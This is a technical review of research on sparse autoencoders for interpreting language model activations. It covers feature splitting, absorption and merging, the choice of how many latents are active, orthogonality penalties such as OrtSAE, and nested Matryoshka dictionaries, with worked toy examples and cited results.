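*Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* reports that SAEs in GPT-2 often used many latents with no clear meaning to represent a property with only two values, such as which of two names comes first. Makelov and colleagues reproduced the problem with data from two Gaussian clusters in 100 dimensions. Two latents, one per cluster, would describe the structure of the data, but 1,000 latents give a lower loss regardless of the strength of the L1 penalty or the amount of data.

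A short calculation explains why. If a single latent is active, let *r* be the inner product of its atom with the activation **h**. The best coefficient is *r* − λ/2, and the loss is then

‖**h**‖² − (*r* − λ/2)².

For any λ weak enough to leave the latent active, the loss falls as *r* grows, that is, as the atom points more directly at the activation. Two atoms aimed at the cluster centers don't capture the scatter around them. With 500 atoms spread around each center, one is usually closer to any given point than the center is. Even if the atoms' offsets from the center are random, choosing the best one removes about 9% of the squared error while keeping only one latent active. More data does not help, because new points have the same scatter.

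Both dictionaries have an L0 of 1, so L0 gives no reason to choose the simpler one. Description length does, because identifying the active latent takes about 10 bits with 1,000 latents and 1 bit with two. The larger dictionary has the shorter description length only if its better reconstruction saves more than the nine extra bits.

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the latents of large SAEs are basic units by training a second SAE, a meta-SAE, on the atoms of the first. Many atoms were combinations of simpler parts. A latent for Einstein, for example, split into "German", "physicist" and "starts with E". According to Bussmann and colleagues, this work also found that only a third of the latents in an SAE twice the size represented new concepts, while the rest covered concepts similar to those in the smaller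 SAE.

Some evidence suggests that larger SAEs also add stable features. *A Theory of Atomic Features and Four Testable Predictions* reports that, on two large embedding models, SAEs of increasing size recover a growing set of these features, including some at each level of a hierarchy.

### Merging features that occur together

Absorption and splitting involve general and specific concepts, but an SAE can also merge logically independent features. A single latent for "red triangle" uses one coefficient where separate latents for "red" and "triangle" would use two, like the combined atoms in the discussion of description length.

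In *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?*, Till (2024) argues that such merging can prevent an SAE from learning rare features. Suppose an SAE has three latents for three features. Features 1 and 2 are common and often occur together, and feature 3 is rare. The SAE can give each feature its own latent, or it can use the third latent for "1 and 2 together" and leave feature 3 unrepresented.

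Suppose the directions are orthogonal, the coefficients are 1, feature 3 always occurs alone, and λ is 0.2. The merged latent lowers the loss by about 0.107 on each input that contains both common features, but omitting feature 3 adds 0.81 to it each time that feature occurs. Merging therefore gives the lower loss if those inputs are more than about 7.6 times as common as feature 3. A larger dictionary has room for all four latents, but Till points out that the extra latents can also represent further combinations, such as the same two features in different proportions.

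Bricken and colleagues found separate latents for "the" in mathematical prose and "the" in physics writing, and suggested that the network might contain even finer distinctions. Till proposes instead that the network has one feature for "the" and one for each subject, and that the SAE created the combinations. Under both accounts, the atoms for these latents should be close together, so the angles between them can't show which account is correct.

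### Too few or too many active latents

TopK and BatchTopK SAEs have no L1 penalty, but researchers must still choose how many latents can be active. They usually treat this choice as a trade-off between sparsity and accuracy. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, show that a poor choice also changes the directions the SAE learns.

The researchers generated activations from five orthogonal features, with two active on average. The first feature tended to be active when any of the other four was. An SAE with an average of two active latents learned all five directions. The researchers then started another SAE at the correct solution but allowed it an average of only 1.8 active latents. During training, the atoms for the other four features each acquired a component of the first feature's direction. When the first feature was negatively correlated with the others, this component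 was negative.

This happens because the SAE no longer has enough active latents to represent every active feature separately. An active latent is evidence about which other features are likely to be present, so mixing their directions into its atom reduces the average error. Negative correlations between features are very common in language because most topics exclude most others. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that a latent for French poetry might therefore contain a negative amount of "Harry Potter".

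In a larger test with 50 features, 11 of them active on average, an SAE limited to five active latents had a squared error of 2.73, while the true dictionary had an error of 4.88 under the same limit. They also prove that when the limit is too low, the true dictionary is not even a local minimum, so training moves away from it. Developers often compare SAEs by reconstruction error at equal sparsity, which in this case would lead them to reject the correct dictionary.

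Allowing too many active latents also mixes features. With 18 allowed in the same test, some latents were wrong, though many were still correct. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) gives a more extreme example with a toy model that represents 22 features in eight dimensions. TopK SAEs with four active latents recovered all 22 directions. SAEs with 13 recovered only 11% of them, although their reconstruction error was about a thirtieth of that of the SAEs with four. With more active latents than dimensions, an SAE can reconstruct activations well even if its latents' directions are wrong.

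Nobody knows the right L0, or number of active latents, for real models. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest looking at the average absolute cosine between atoms. In their toy models, this average was lowest at the true L0, because atoms that mix features share components, which raises the cosine between them. On Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, the average rose sharply when fewer than about 200 latents were active, and sparse probing also worked best near 200. Many published SAEs use fewer than 100 active latents.

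Other evidence points to lower numbers of active latents. In Gemma-2-2B, Chanin and colleagues found the cleanest first-letter latents with 25–50 active latents in the first half of the layers and 50–100 in the second half. A single number may not suit every latent, since with 750 active, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso saw signs that some were active too often and others too rarely. The features in their main toy models are also orthogonal, so the overlap measured by cosine is lowest at the correct number of active latents, but this might not hold in a network whose feature directions overlap.

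*Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality* (2025) instead chooses the number of active atoms for each input, so that the length of the code matches the length of the activation. This method also relies on near-orthogonality, because the two lengths are guaranteed to agree only if the active atoms are orthogonal.

### Penalizing overlap between atoms

Absorbed and merged atoms overlap with the atoms for the features they contain. If a network's directions are nearly orthogonal, penalizing overlap should therefore bring an SAE's atoms closer to those directions. Till proposed such a penalty partly to test whether the directions are nearly orthogonal. If they aren't, forcing the atoms apart should make the reconstruction much worse.

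Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025), in *OrtSAE*, tried this on Gemma-2-2B with SAEs of 65,536 latents. Comparing every pair of atoms would take over two billion cosines per training step, so they used a shortcut:

1. Divide the atoms at random into eight groups of 8,192.
2. For each atom, find its largest cosine with another atom in the same group.
3. Square these cosines, average them, and add 0.25 times the average to the loss.

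The groups change at each step, so any two atoms eventually fall in the same group. The penalty applies only to positive cosines, so two atoms can still point in opposite directions, as many features did in the toy models. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) uses a simpler penalty on the squared inner products between all atoms.

With 70 active latents, OrtSAE reduced absorption by 65% and merging by 15% compared with traditional SAEs. In one example, a latent in a traditional SAE was active only on the word "Queen". Its atom was close to a sum of two OrtSAE atoms, one for that word and one for titles and royalty. OrtSAE took 4–11% longer to train, and its reconstructions were slightly worse. Scores for automated interpretability, sparse probing and editing with RAVEL stayed about the same. Korznikov and colleagues also report a 6% gain on spurious correlation removal, but Chanin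 advises against using that test, based on an audit.

The absorption result is more informative than the merging result. Korznikov and colleagues measured merging by training a meta-SAE on the atoms and recording how much of their variance it explained. Pushing atoms apart reduces the parts they share, whether or not it brings them closer to the network's features. *Tree SAE* (2026) measures merging by each atom's largest cosine with any other atom, which is almost exactly what OrtSAE penalizes. The absorption test is more independent of that penalty because it checks whether latents detect the first letters of words.

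Near-orthogonality does well by Till's test. On layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, the variance explained fell only from 0.843 to 0.836. This is weak support, though, because SAEs whose atoms had to stay close to random directions also reconstructed activations fairly well.

The example with "short" also suggests that such a penalty cannot fully prevent absorption in an SAE with an L1 cost. For small δ, absorption lowers the L1 cost in proportion to δ but raises the squared cosine between the atoms only in proportion to δ². A small enough amount of absorption therefore lowers the total loss, however strong the penalty.

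### Nested dictionaries

Bussmann and colleagues address absorption without penalizing overlap. Their Matryoshka SAE, named after the Russian nesting dolls, contains several dictionaries of increasing size, each of which includes all the smaller ones. Training minimizes the sum of their reconstruction errors,

L = Σ ‖**h** − **ĥ**ₘ‖²,

where **ĥ**ₘ is the reconstruction from the first *m* latents alone. The first few latents must reconstruct every activation as well as they can without help, so they tend to learn general concepts. Later latents can add details.

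Suppose the smallest dictionary contains only the latent for "starts with S", and a larger one adds the latent for "short". If the first latent is active on "short", the small dictionary reconstructs (1, 1) as (1, 0), with a squared error of 1. If absorption switches the first latent off, the error rises to 2. With a λ of 0.2, absorption reduces the L1 penalty by only 0.12, so it no longer lowers the total loss.

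Bussmann and colleagues found that nesting cut the absorption rate for first letters from 0.49 to 0.05. Korznikov and colleagues compared the methods on layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, again with 70 active latents:

| SAE | Variance explained | Average cosine with the closest atom | Merging | Absorption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.843 | 0.354 | 0.490 | 0.220 |
| OrtSAE | 0.836 | 0.112 | 0.340 | 0.095 |
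| Matryoshka | 0.811 | 0.148 | 0.349 | 0.015 |

The Matryoshka SAE had much less absorption than OrtSAE. Its atoms also overlapped far less than those of the ordinary SAE, although its loss does not penalize overlap. This suggests that much of the overlap between ordinary SAE atoms comes from the pressure for sparsity rather than the network.

Nesting creates its own problem, because the small dictionaries do not have enough latents for all the features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe how SAEs that are too narrow mix correlated features, an effect called feature hedging. Suppose a dictionary with one latent has to reconstruct a broad feature, and a narrow feature accompanies it a fifth of the time. The best single atom tilts from the broad direction towards the narrow one, with which it has a cosine of 0.23. The larger dictionaries in a Matryoshka SAE counteract this mixing, so the result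 is a compromise.

An SAE with less absorption can also still miss some of the right directions. Matryoshka SAEs missed most of the known directions in the harder artificial tests. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds that nesting can still produce different features across training runs or levels of sparsity. In *C²R*, Jin, Wang and colleagues attribute splitting and absorption to SAEs choosing a code for each input separately, and add a penalty for using latents inconsistently across inputs.

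### When the network itself keeps concepts close

OrtSAE removes nearly all the overlap between atoms. The average cosine between an atom and the atom closest to it is 0.11, compared with about 0.09 for random atoms in the same number of dimensions. But some directions in real networks seem to overlap, such as those for neighboring days of the week.

Suppose a network has directions for "king" and "queen" with a cosine of 0.5. An SAE could learn these two directions, or it could learn three orthogonal atoms: one for royalty, one for what is particular to "king", and one for what is particular to "queen". Each word would then be 0.71 times the royalty atom plus 0.71 times its own atom. Both dictionaries reconstruct the activations exactly. A sparsity penalty favors the two overlapping atoms, because the L1 norm of the coefficients is 1 per word instead of 1.41, while a penalty on overlap favors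 the three orthogonal atoms.

The right dictionary depends on which directions the rest of the network uses, as it did for the animals and their attributes. If later layers use the royalty direction, the penalty has recovered a feature that sparsity had hidden, as may have happened with "Queen". If they use only the directions for the two words, the royalty feature is an artifact of the penalty.

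Forcing atoms apart can also give misleading coefficients. In the made-up layer, French lies at (1, 0) and verse at (0.6, 0.8). If an SAE keeps the French atom and makes the other atom orthogonal to it, every poem adds 0.6 to the French latent's coefficient, even if the poem is in Italian.

The OrtSAE experiments don't settle whether the penalty uncovers real features or produces spurious directions. About 9% of OrtSAE's atoms had no counterpart in an ordinary SAE, meaning no atom with a cosine of at least 0.2, while 1.5% of the ordinary SAE's atoms had no counterpart in OrtSAE. Korznikov and colleagues count the unmatched OrtSAE atoms as newly discovered features, but a penalty that produced spurious directions would also lead to unmatched atoms.

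*From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) imposes a weaker condition. Its SAE uses matching pursuit, which encourages atoms at different levels of a hierarchy to be orthogonal but allows atoms at the same level to overlap. Such an SAE could have one atom for days of the week and seven overlapping atoms for the individual days.

Till warned that too strong a penalty on cosines between features could hide features that really are aligned, and suggested penalizing large cosines heavily and small ones lightly. But the absorbed atom for "short" had a cosine of 0.71 with the atom for "starts with S", about as high as the cosine between neighboring weekdays can be, so a cutoff on the cosine alone couldn't remove the overlap caused by absorption and keep the one between weekdays.
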